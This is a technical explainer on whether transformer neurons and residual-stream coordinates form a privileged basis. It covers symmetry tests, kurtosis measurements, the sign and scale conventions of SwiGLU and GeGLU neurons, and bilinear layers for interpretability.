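# Gated activations, normalization layers and the privileged neuron basis in modern transformers

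## What makes a basis privileged, and how to test for it

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, stored as a long list of numbers called coordinates. The coordinates depend on the choice of axes, which is called a basis. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the vector itself, so its length and its distances to other vectors stay the same. The network's software stores each vector in one particular basis.

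A basis is privileged when the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions in the same space. This matters for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, because much of that field consists of picking one coordinate and looking at the texts that make it large. If the basis is not privileged, each coordinate is an arbitrary mixture of whatever the network represents, and a randomly chosen direction would be just as useful to examine.

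### Neurons and residual coordinates

A transformer is a stack of blocks, and a vector for each token, called the residual stream, runs through all of them. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only through what they write to it and read from it. They do both through matrices, so reading and writing are linear.

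Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens. Its heads work in parallel. Each head reads linearly from the residual stream at the current and earlier tokens, averages the results with weights that depend on how well the tokens match, and adds a linear projection of that average to the stream at the current token. Like the feed-forward layer, attention reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps, so it does not itself privilege the stream's axes.

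The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one or two matrices, applies a nonlinear function coordinate by coordinate to get a wider hidden vector, then multiplies that by a last matrix, the down projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the residual vector has 4,096 coordinates and the hidden vector has 11,008. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector just before the down projection. The simplest designs use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most current open-weight models use SwiGLU, where a neuron's value is the product of two linear functions of the layer's input, one of which is first passed through a smooth nonlinear function. A normalization step rescales the residual vector to a standard size before it enters each layer.

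The neurons and the residual coordinates could each have a privileged basis, and the answer differs between them. The two are easy to mix up because some papers call a residual coordinate a "neuron", including *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026).

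### The symmetry test

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a test that needs only the network's equations. We multiply the vector by an invertible matrix M (one that another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo) and check whether some change to the neighbouring weights restores the network's output for every input. If so, the network computes the same function in the new coordinates, and nothing in its equations picks out the old ones.

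A layer with no nonlinearity computes a hidden vector h = Ax and an output y = Bh. If we replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, the hidden vector becomes Mh but the output is still BM⁻¹MAx = BAx. M can be a rotation, a stretch or a shear.

With ReLU, adjusting the output weights no longer compensates for a rotation, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose their linear readings for some token are −5 and 5, and their output weights are 2 and 1. Rotating the readings with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives −7 and −1. If the layer is linear, its output before the rotation is 2 × (−5) + 1 × 5 = −5. After the rotation, the adjusted output weights 0.4 and 2.2 give the same output, 0.4 × (−7) + 2.2 × (−1) = −5. With ReLU, the original neurons take the values 0 and 5, so the output is 5. The rotated neurons both take the value 0, so the output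 is 0 for any choice of output weights.

With ReLU, swapping the two neurons along with their output weights does not change the sum. Neither does doubling a neuron's pre-activation and halving its output weight, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). Flipping the signs of a neuron's pre-activation and output weight does change the sum, because ReLU(5) = 5 but ReLU(−5) = 0.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For a function σ that acts on each coordinate separately, they look for every invertible matrix A with a partner B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. When σ is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies. ReLU allows only permutations combined with positive rescalings, and the sigmoid allows only permutations. A power such as z² allows permutations combined with any nonzero rescaling. They also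 prove that, for ReLU, any finite set of rays from the origin that all the permitted matrices preserve must lie along the coordinate axes, so the layer's symmetries alone are enough to recover its axes.

The test on a real network used a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. The inputs to one ReLU layer were transformed, the network was frozen up to that point, and the later layers were trained for another 50 epochs to adapt. A random permutation with positive rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. The algebra predicts this, because the next layer's weights can exactly undo the permutation and rescaling but cannot undo the rotation.

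A basis is architecturally privileged when rotating it changes the function and no change to the model's weights can undo the effect. The neuron basis is privileged in this way, including in SwiGLU models. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that the down projection in these models can absorb its side of a rotation, but the matrices that produce the hidden vector cannot absorb theirs. The paper also applies the test inside attention, where the result can depend on the rotation. Changing the model's weights can undo any rotation of the value vectors, which carry the content that a head moves. For queries and keys, whose match sets the attention weights, it can undo only rotations within separate pairs of coordinates, because the usual way of encoding a token's position already rotates each pair by its own angle.

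Every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so a change of coordinates has to be the same at every layer, with every matrix that reads or writes the stream adjusted to match. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that rotating the stream this way leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and concluded that the stream has no privileged basis. Normalization narrows the allowed changes from invertible matrices to rotations. RMSNorm, the usual choice in current open-weight models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation preserves but a stretch generally does not. *ARO* (2026) derives from this an exact rotational symmetry of the whole network. RMSNorm normally also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains as an exception. It also says that a privileged basis emerges in the stream anyway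 in practice. The equations give little reason to expect this, so detecting such a basis requires measurement.

### The kurtosis test

Observed privilege is a fact about a trained model: its activations have different statistics along the axes than along random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, chose kurtosis to detect it. Treat the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample of numbers x with mean m, and compute

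K = mean of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [mean of (x − m)²]²

then average K over many tokens. The fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight. In a vector of 1,000 coordinates that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, K is about 3. Replace a single one of them with a value 20 times the typical size, and K jumps to about 83.

An arbitrary basis should give a kurtosis of 3, by the following argument. A feature here is any property of the text that the model represents as a direction in the space. If the axes mean nothing, each feature points in a random direction relative to them. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescale the result, which works because such points are spread evenly in all directions. The coordinates of one feature's direction therefore look like a Gaussian sample. An activation vector is a weighted sum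 of feature directions, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so its coordinates should also look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3.

A randomly rotated copy of the same activations is a convenient control. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model, its kurtosis fell from far above 3 to almost exactly 3. This happens because rotation spreads each large value across many coordinates. In a 1,000-coordinate vector, a value of 20 contributes only about 0.6 to a typical coordinate after rotation. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) includes a lemma that densely mixing d independent coordinates shrinks excess kurtosis (K minus 3) by a factor of about d.

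Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) measured the kurtosis of neuron activations in recent models for *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, a study of how to store activations in four bits, which large outliers make harder. At the input to the down projection, the excess kurtosis was 222 in Llama-3.2-3B and 333, 459 and 765 in the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. After a rotation that mixed all the neurons of a layer, it was between −0.13 and 0 in all four models. Rotating only within blocks of 512 neurons left an excess of 5.9 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Neurons therefore have observed privilege, by a wide margin, as well as architectural privilege. The normalized residual vectors that the attention and feed-forward layers read also had positive excess kurtosis, from 4 to 24 in Llama and from 71 to 228 in the Qwen models.

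A kurtosis near 3 is much harder to interpret than one far above it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a privileged basis can produce this result if every feature has its own axis and the features' strengths follow a Gaussian. They think this unlikely in practice, since many features seem to be absent from most texts, and rare features produce heavy tails. Departures above and below 3 can also cancel. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that a vector whose coordinates are +1 and −1 in equal numbers has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A basis where some values are similar in size and others are extreme could therefore average out to 3. A layer can also have architectural privilege that the statistics don't show. Before training, when the weights are random, the inputs to a ReLU are close to Gaussian, yet rotating them changes the function.

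Kurtosis values from different papers may not be comparable, because the term is used for at least four quantities. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses the centred version above, computed for each layer and token position. Other papers report excess kurtosis. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) deliberately does not subtract the mean, because the low-precision arithmetic it studies does not subtract it either. The denominator in its printed formula reads as the variance of the squared entries, which would give 1.5 for a Gaussian and fall towards 1 as outliers grew, but the text says that outliers increase the measure. The intended denominator is presumably the square of the mean square.

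He et al. use a different measure. They compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then take the uncentred kurtosis of those d values. The result ranges from 1, when all the values are equal, to d, when one coordinate dominates.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for a Gaussian | Relation to centred kurtosis K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred kurtosis | mean (x − m)⁴ ÷ [mean (x − m)²]² | 3 | K itself |
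| Excess kurtosis | K − 3 | 0 | add 3 to get K |
| Uncentred kurtosis | mean x⁴ ÷ [mean x²]² | 3 if the mean is zero, otherwise less | (K + 4gr + 6r² + r⁴) ÷ (1 + r²)² |
| Kurtosis of the coordinates' average sizes | uncentred formula, applied to each coordinate's root mean square over tokens | 1 if all coordinates have the same spread | no conversion |

In the third row, r is the mean divided by the standard deviation and g is the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness. The centred and uncentred values are about the same when the mean is close to zero, but they can differ noticeably for ReLU neurons, whose outputs are never negative.

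The measure in the last row can't be converted to the others because it averages over tokens first, which discards the information they use. If each of 1,000 neurons has the value 1 on its own 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, so that ten are active at any time, K is about 98 at every token. He and colleagues' measure gives exactly 1, because all the neurons are equally large on average. It detects coordinates that are large on most texts but misses a code in which different neurons are active on different tokens, which is the kind of code that someone interpreting single neurons hopes to find.

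Rescaling is less of a worry because multiplying the whole vector by one number, as in dividing by the root mean square, leaves K unchanged. Gains that differ between coordinates do change K, and a measurement taken before normalization may not match one taken after.

### Privilege and meaning

Kurtosis can reveal that the axes look unusual, but not what they represent. De Varda and colleagues tested whether residual coordinates recur across models. They compared one model with the others in a set of 12. For each pair, they used some of the sentences to match each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the randomly rotated ones. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. A rotation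 they optimized for the match produced a much higher correlation than either.

They also measured the gap over the course of training, using pairs of Pythia models (a family of open models with published checkpoints) that differed only in random seed and data order. Averaged over five sizes, the gap was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. This fits a residual stream that has little or no architectural privilege but acquires some observed privilege during training. The researchers excluded a few tokens, above all the first in a sentence, because their activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results. The same precaution applies to any test by rotation, because rotation spreads a huge coordinate over every axis, and this alone can make the original axes look special.

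De Varda and colleagues separately tested whether the axes that recur across models also represent things a person could name, such as grammatical well-formedness and the emotional tone of words. The original axes again beat random rotations, by 0.02 to 0.05 in correlation, and again fell far short of the best rotation. This small margin gives little support for interpreting residual coordinates one at a time.

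Neurons are better candidates for study, but a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each one has a clear meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues describe one in an image model that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. In blinded experiments on their standard language models, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what a neuron responds to for only 35% of neurons, though all the neurons tested were architecturally privileged. They suggest this may be due to superposition, in which a network benefits from representing more features than it has neurons, so most features have to share neurons. Under this hypothesis, a coordinate-wise nonlinearity still encourages features to align with the neuron axes, but the benefit of representing more features can outweigh that pressure.

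Experiments on image models provide some evidence that the incentive has an effect. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units that an automatic procedure could match to a human concept, then randomly rotated the basis and counted again. Rotation lowered the count in a network with a ReLU at the point of measurement, but not in two networks without a nonlinearity there.

Interpretable directions can also lie off the axes. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that expresses an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. There are usually many more features than coordinates, but only a few are active on any one token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the top-k version, in which the active features are the k with the largest values.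 Because an SAE learns its directions from the activations, researchers can use it on both the residual stream and the neurons.

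## The SwiGLU hidden layer

Under the symmetry test, the neurons of a ReLU layer can only be reordered or rescaled by positive factors. Gated layers such as SwiGLU allow somewhat more freedom, which makes the sign and size of a neuron's activation partly arbitrary, but their neuron basis is still architecturally privileged.

### The family of gated units

A gated neuron has three weight vectors. The gate weights g and the up weights u both read from the layer's input x, giving a gate input z = g · x and an up input y = u · x. The neuron's value is

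h = φ(z) × y

where φ is a fixed function. The neuron then adds h times its third vector, the down weights d, to the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions. The common variants differ only in φ:

- GLU (gated linear unit): φ(z) = sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1
- ReGLU: φ(z) = ReLU(z)
- GeGLU: φ(z) = GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z
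- SwiGLU: φ(z) = SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

SiLU and GELU look like smoothed versions of ReLU. SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 near z = −1.3. Some papers call SiLU "Swish", which gives SwiGLU its name.

Dauphin and colleagues introduced the GLU in 2016. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested it and several variants in the feed-forward layers of the T5 transformer. A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ungated one has two, so he cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. The same rule roughly explains why Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Ungated layers usually have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and two thirds of 4 × 4,096 is about 10,923.

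After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.633 for GeGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU, 1.645 for ReGLU and 1.663 for GLU. The ungated layers scored 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with SiLU. Shazeer ran each full training once, but repeats of a shorter run varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the 0.003 gap between GeGLU and SwiGLU is too small to rank them. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain from gating, but most of it seems to come from the multiplication, since a gated layer with no nonlinear function reached 1.648.

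Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, trace the advantage to faster training. They analyse very wide two-layer networks, whose training depends on a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. For each pair of training examples, an entry in this matrix measures how much a gradient step on one changes the output for the other. Gradient descent is slow when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is much larger than its smallest. Adding a gate multiplies each entry by approximately x · x′ ÷ d, for inputs x and x′ of dimension d. This factor is near 1 for an example paired with itself and near 0 for two unrelated examples, so a step on one example changes the outputs for the others less. For n random Gaussian inputs, the gate reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from the order of n/d to the order of n/d².

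In their experiments, which included GPT-2 and an image model, gated and ungated networks with the same training loss also had a similar gap between training and test loss. This is consistent with gating speeding up training. Queiruga, in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, argues instead that the advantage comes from what the layers can represent. In this account, the product supplies a quadratic term, so a network's error in reconstructing a function falls with the cube of the parameter count rather than the square. Neither explanation requires any single neuron to have a clear meaning.

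### Which changes of coordinates leave the function unchanged

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output as long as each neuron keeps its three weight vectors. Some rescalings don't change it either. A neuron contributes φ(g · x) × (u · x) × d to the output, so if we replace u with cu and d with d/c, the factor c cancels. This works for any nonzero c, including negative numbers, because u · x enters the product linearly. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses both symmetries to align separately trained models before merging them.

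Rescaling a SwiGLU neuron's gate weights changes its output in a way that rescaling its other weights cannot undo. For example, doubling the gate's input from 1 to 2 raises SiLU from 0.73 to 1.76, which is more than double. More generally, SiLU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4 near zero, so multiplying z by a nonzero c multiplies the first term by c and the second by c². A single factor can match both only if c = 1. The same argument rules out rescaling a GELU gate. A ReLU gate can be rescaled by any positive factor, as in an ungated ReLU layer, so a ReGLU neuron has two adjustable scales, one for its gate weights and one for its up-projection weights.

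*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU layer and an ungated ReLU layer have the same number of adjustable scales, one per neuron. In the ReLU layer, the scale moves between the input and output weights. In SwiGLU, it moves between the up and down weights while the gate weights stay fixed.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the symmetries of gated layers are all the combinations of a reordering of the hidden units with non-zero rescalings. Of these, only the signed permutations preserve lengths, and *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that they are exact symmetries of gated layers. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) correctly excludes general rotations for SwiGLU, but it lists only permutations and omits sign changes and rescalings.

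| Hidden layer | Neuron's value | Rescaling that the down weights can cancel | Is the sign a convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated ReLU | ReLU(z) | input weights, by a positive number | no |
| Ungated squared ReLU | ReLU(z)² | input weights, by a positive number | no |
| Ungated GELU | GELU(z) | none | no |
| ReGLU | ReLU(z) × y | gate weights, by a positive number; up weights, by any non-zero number | yes |
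| GeGLU | GELU(z) × y | up weights, by any non-zero number | yes |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(z) × y | up weights, by any non-zero number | yes |
| SwiGLU with y clamped to between −k and k | SiLU(z) × clamped y | up weights, by −1 only | yes |

All seven layers allow their neurons to be reordered. With squared ReLU, multiplying the input weights by c multiplies the neuron's value by c², so the down weights have to be divided by c² to compensate. Clamping replaces any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. If the limits are symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of both the up and down weights still leaves the function unchanged, but doubling the up weights would push more values past the limits and change the function.

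The same ambiguity appears in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, where Shi and Fu (2026) study how far a gated layer's inputs and outputs determine its weights. They combine each neuron's up and down weights into one matrix, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the outputs unchanged.

Each of these symmetries maps every neuron axis onto itself or another neuron axis. Godfrey and colleagues speculated that the limited symmetries of ReLU networks might justify the practice of studying individual neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them. The same argument applies to SwiGLU, except that the sign of each axis is arbitrary.

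### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose that, for some token, one SwiGLU neuron has gate input 2 and up input 1, and another has gate input −1 and up input 3. Since SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76 and SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.27, the neurons' values are 1.76 × 1 = 1.76 and −0.27 × 3 = −0.81. If their down weights to one output coordinate are 2 and 1, together they add 2 × 1.76 + 1 × (−0.81) ≈ 2.7 to that coordinate.

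Flipping the sign of the second neuron's up weights changes its up input to −3 and its value to 0.81. If its down weight also changes from 1 to −1, the output is still 2.72, and it matches the original for every other token too.

A 45-degree rotation of the two hidden values gives (1.76 + 0.81) ÷ √2 = 1.82 and (1.76 − 0.81) ÷ √2 = 0.68. Rotating the down weights the same way gives 0.71 and 2.12 and keeps the output at 2.72. The gate and up weights, though, now have to produce the hidden values 1.82 and 0.68, and rotating both sets by 45 degrees does not achieve this. The gate inputs become 2.12 and 0.71 and the up inputs become −1.41 and 2.83, so the hidden values are −2.68 and 1.34, and the output is 0.95 instead of 2.72.

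No other choice of gate and up weights works for every input. The first rotated neuron would have to equal the difference of the two original values, divided by √2. That difference is zero when SiLU(z₁) × y₁ = SiLU(z₂) × y₂. With the gate inputs at 2 and −1, this happens along the line y₂ = −6.55 y₁. With both gate inputs at 1, it happens along y₂ = y₁, and other gate inputs give lines in still other directions. A single gated neuron, by contrast, is zero only where its gate input or its up input is zero. Each of these is one linear condition on x, so for fixed z₁ and z₂ it gives a line whose direction never changes. Two fixed directions can't reproduce a line that turns. (The argument assumes that the four original readings can vary independently, which two neurons with four linearly independent weight vectors satisfy.)

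### The sign and size of an activation

If a neuron's activation is −0.81 on some text, reversing the signs of its up and down weights changes the activation to +0.81 and leaves the model's output the same. Training does not favor either version, because initial weights are usually random and symmetric around zero, and common optimizers such as Adam treat a weight and its negative alike. If the neuron's up and down weights had started with the opposite signs, training would have produced the same model with those signs reversed.

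The neuron writes h × d, which stays the same when the signs of both h and d are flipped, so the sign of the activation alone doesn't show whether the neuron is promoting or suppressing something. If a neuron is positive on one group of texts and negative on another, a flip swaps the signs but keeps the groups separate. An ungated ReLU neuron is simpler to interpret in this respect because its activation is never negative.

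Comparing the sizes of different neurons' activations can also be misleading. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and down weights of length 0.1, and another has an activation of 2 and down weights of length 1. The first adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream and the second adds one of length 2, so ranking them by raw activation puts them in the wrong order. The product of the activation's absolute value and the length of the down weights doesn't depend on the scale convention. Comparing one neuron's activations across texts needs no correction.

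Software already moves these scales around. Li and colleagues note that AWQ, a method for storing weights at low precision, shifts scaling factors into the up weights of SwiGLU layers. A compressed copy of a model can therefore have different activation sizes from the original for reasons unrelated to rounding.

Weight decay limits this arbitrariness during training. It penalizes the squared lengths of both vectors, and for a given product of the lengths, the penalty is smallest when they are equal. Even if every neuron reached that balance, neurons that write more strongly would have longer down-weight vectors, so raw activations would still understate their contributions.

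It is less clear how much the correction matters in practice. *Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026), a method for speeding up SwiGLU models by skipping neurons, ranks neurons by raw activation size alone. Keeping only the 30% with the largest values for each token raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models tested. The raw ranking evidently finds most of the neurons that matter as a group, but it could still misplace individual neurons. Anyone could also ruin the ranking by rescaling the up weights in a way that doesn't change what the model computes.

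Gradients depend on the convention too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the gradients of the up and down weights scale in opposite directions, so ranking neurons by the size of either gradient is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient with respect to that activation avoids the problem, because c multiplies one and divides the other.

The convention also affects the kurtosis that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured for neuron activations. Multiplying a single neuron's up weights by a huge number and shrinking its down weights to match would drive the kurtosis up towards the number of neurons in the layer. Their measurement suits their purpose, since low-precision formats have to store the activations at their actual scale. It would be more convincing evidence about how a model uses its neurons if they had first multiplied each activation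 by the length of that neuron's down-weight vector.

### Large gate inputs

SiLU multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), which approaches 1 as z grows. The output is 88% of the input at z = 2 and 99.3% at z = 5. When the gate input g · x is large and positive, the neuron's value is therefore close to the product (g · x) × (u · x). Doubling both the gate input and the up input u · x roughly quadruples this value, whereas doubling the input to an ungated ReLU neuron would only double its value. The gate and up weights also become nearly interchangeable, since swapping them doesn't change the product. When the gate input is close to zero, SiLU(z) is about z/2, so the neuron's value is roughly half the product. When the gate input is large and negative, the neuron's value is close to zero, whatever the up input.

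Large gate inputs are uncommon but account for much of the layer's activity. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) trained small language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and measured gate inputs above 0.88. These were 2.7% of gate inputs in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger one, but they produced 49% and 55% of the total squared size of the hidden values. Not all of these neurons were close to a plain product, because SiLU(0.88) is only 71% of 0.88.

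When Ge and colleagues removed the gate's response in the positive tail of the trained models, the loss rose by 0.40 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger. They also trained models from scratch with a different gate, proportional to tanh(z) ÷ cosh(z), which peaks at 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. Those models ended within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's loss. A trained SwiGLU model depends on its large gate inputs, but a model of this size can be trained to work without them. The replacement gate also has a symmetry that SiLU lacks. Because it is an odd function, flipping the sign of a neuron's gate weights only flips the sign of the neuron's value, and flipping the sign of its down weights cancels the change.

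### Measuring how strongly an activation breaks rotation

The symmetry test gives a yes-or-no answer, and ReLU, GELU and SiLU all fail to commute with rotations. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the question into one of degree. For an activation function σ, a vector p of inputs to it and a random rotation R, they define the equivariance error as

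average of |σ(Rp) − Rσ(p)|² ÷ average of |σ(p)|²

The measure is zero if rotating the function's input always gives the same result as rotating its output. It was computed on the inputs that occur in trained networks.

Their main test network classified handwritten digits and had 16 layers, each of which added σ(Wh) to a 256-coordinate residual vector h. They also measured the alignment between adjacent layers, defined as the average absolute cosine between the input directions to which the layers' weight matrices respond most strongly.

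| Activation | Equivariance error | Alignment between layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.257 |
| Tanh | 0.635 | 0.846 |
| ReLU | 193 | 0.959 |
| GELU | 206 | 0.964 |
| SiLU | 247 | 0.965 |

The very large errors depend on the trained networks as much as on the activation functions. A rotation preserves the length of p, so an error of 193 for ReLU is possible only if nearly all of that length comes from negative coordinates, which ReLU sets to zero. Rotation then moves some of it into positive coordinates, making the output at least ten times larger. SiLU's higher error of 247 therefore does not show that it is inherently a stronger symmetry breaker than ReLU.

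The degree of symmetry breaking seems to matter. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope, where ReLU sets them to zero. It has the same symmetries for any slope strictly between 0 and 1, but the alignment rose from 0.265 to 0.911 as the slope fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Jeong and colleagues explain this through drift. In a network with no activation function, the weights of neighbouring layers can change in many ways without changing the function. The loss does not penalize these changes, so they build up during training. When the researchers removed these changes from every update, the alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over a period in which it otherwise fell to 0.16.

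They then trained a small Llama-style transformer with 34 million parameters and 8 layers. With SiLU, the alignment of the gate weights between neighbouring layers was 0.66. Removing the activation function, which leaves the plain product of the gate and up inputs, reduced it to 0.37 but raised perplexity only from 41.9 to 43.2, or about 3%. Shazeer similarly found the layer without a nonlinearity about 1% worse than SwiGLU in perplexity. The alignment of the up weights rose from 0.23 to 0.36, as one might expect if the activation function acts mainly on the weights it directly follows. Gate alignment was higher with ReLU (0.82) and GELU (0.80) than with SiLU. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gate weights of Llama-3.1-8B also had a high alignment, 0.80.

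The alignment concerns a frame of reference that layers share, not whether neurons carry meanings. The gate weights respond most strongly to a direction in the residual stream. Rotating the layer's hidden coordinates wouldn't change that direction, so this measurement can't distinguish the neuron basis from a random one. In the digit classifier, the hidden space and the residual space coincide because each neuron writes directly to one residual coordinate. In a transformer, the down weights map the hidden space to the residual space.

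### Feed-forward units in open-weight models

Liu and colleagues describe SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models. Google's open Gemma models use GeGLU, which has the same symmetries. In both units, the sign and scale of each neuron are conventions, unlike in older ungated models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

| Model | Feed-forward unit | Arbitrary for each neuron | Source |
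|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SwiGLU | position, sign, scale | Liu and colleagues |
| Mistral | SwiGLU | position, sign, scale | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | SwiGLU | position, sign, scale | Shi and Fu |
| Gemma | GeGLU | position, sign, scale | Shi and Fu |
| T5 v1.1 (small) | GeGLU | position, sign, scale | Shi and Fu |
| GPT-2, BERT | ungated GELU | position | Li and colleagues |

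## Bilinear layers, which drop the gate's nonlinearity

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the function φ. Each neuron's value is the plain product of its gate and up inputs:

h = (g · x) × (u · x)

The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples h. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed the bilinear layer as an architecture that researchers could analyse more easily than the usual ones. The layer's neurons have architectural privilege, but researchers can also describe everything it computes without referring to neurons.

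### Sharkey's argument

Suppose the layer's input contains two features, so that x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are directions and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths. Multiplying out the neuron's value gives

h = a₁² (g · f₁)(u · f₁) + a₁a₂ [(g · f₁)(u · f₂) + (g · f₂)(u · f₁)] + a₂² (g · f₂)(u · f₂)

More features add more terms, but no term involves more than two features. An ungated ReLU neuron has no such expansion, because whether it is active depends on all the features together. Sharkey argued that researchers could study each pair of features in a bilinear layer separately and add up the results.

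The parts of x can also be the token's embedding and the outputs of the attention heads. Sharkey used this to write a one-layer transformer as a sum of separate paths, including paths that multiply the outputs of two heads. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had done this only for transformers without feed-forward layers.

The note contains no experiments and leaves open whether bilinear layers stay competitive in larger models. Sharkey suggested studying the largest pairwise interactions, statistically independent directions, or the components that a tensor decomposition finds, rather than single neurons.

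### The interaction matrix

Choose a direction w in the residual stream, such as one that makes a particular next token more likely, and ask how far the layer's output points along it. Neuron i contributes (w · dᵢ)(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x). Adding up the neurons gives

output along w = xᵀQx, where Q = Σᵢ (w · dᵢ) gᵢuᵢᵀ

The outer product gᵢuᵢᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is neuron i's a-th gate weight times its b-th up weight. Q is the interaction matrix for w, and a function of the form xᵀQx is a quadratic form.

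The entry of Q in row a and column b multiplies xₐxᵦ, and so does the entry in row b and column a. Only their sum affects the output, so we can replace both with their average. This turns Q into its symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, without changing the function. For a single neuron, the symmetric part is (guᵀ + ugᵀ)/2, which stays the same if we swap the gate weights g and the up weights u.

A quadratic form also has the same value at x and −x, so a bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish an input from its opposite. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that biases on the two input projections would add linear and constant terms. They left biases out of most of their models because doing so didn't hurt performance.

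### Why the neurons are still privileged

A bilinear layer allows more changes to its weights than SwiGLU does without changing its output. We can reorder the neurons, multiply a neuron's gate weights by any nonzero a and its up weights by any nonzero b (dividing its down weights by ab), or swap its gate and up weights. SwiGLU doesn't allow the swap or the gate rescaling. But the hidden vector can change only in the ways it can in SwiGLU, through the order, sign and scale of its coordinates, and the swap leaves it unchanged.

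A bilinear layer's neurons still can't be rotated freely. One neuron's symmetric interaction matrix has rank at most 2, because it involves only the directions g and u. Rotating two neurons by 45 degrees would require a new neuron with the value (h₁ + h₂)/√2. If the four weight vectors are linearly independent, that neuron's matrix would have rank 4, so no single pair of gate and up weights can produce it. The elementwise product therefore privileges the neurons even without SiLU.

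### A description without neurons

We can stack the symmetric interaction matrices for all the residual coordinates into a third-order tensor. It has one index for the output coordinate and two for the input coordinates, but none for neurons. For a layer the size of Llama 2 7B's, the tensor would have about 69 billion entries, compared with 135 million in the three weight matrices, so researchers usually work with slices of it.

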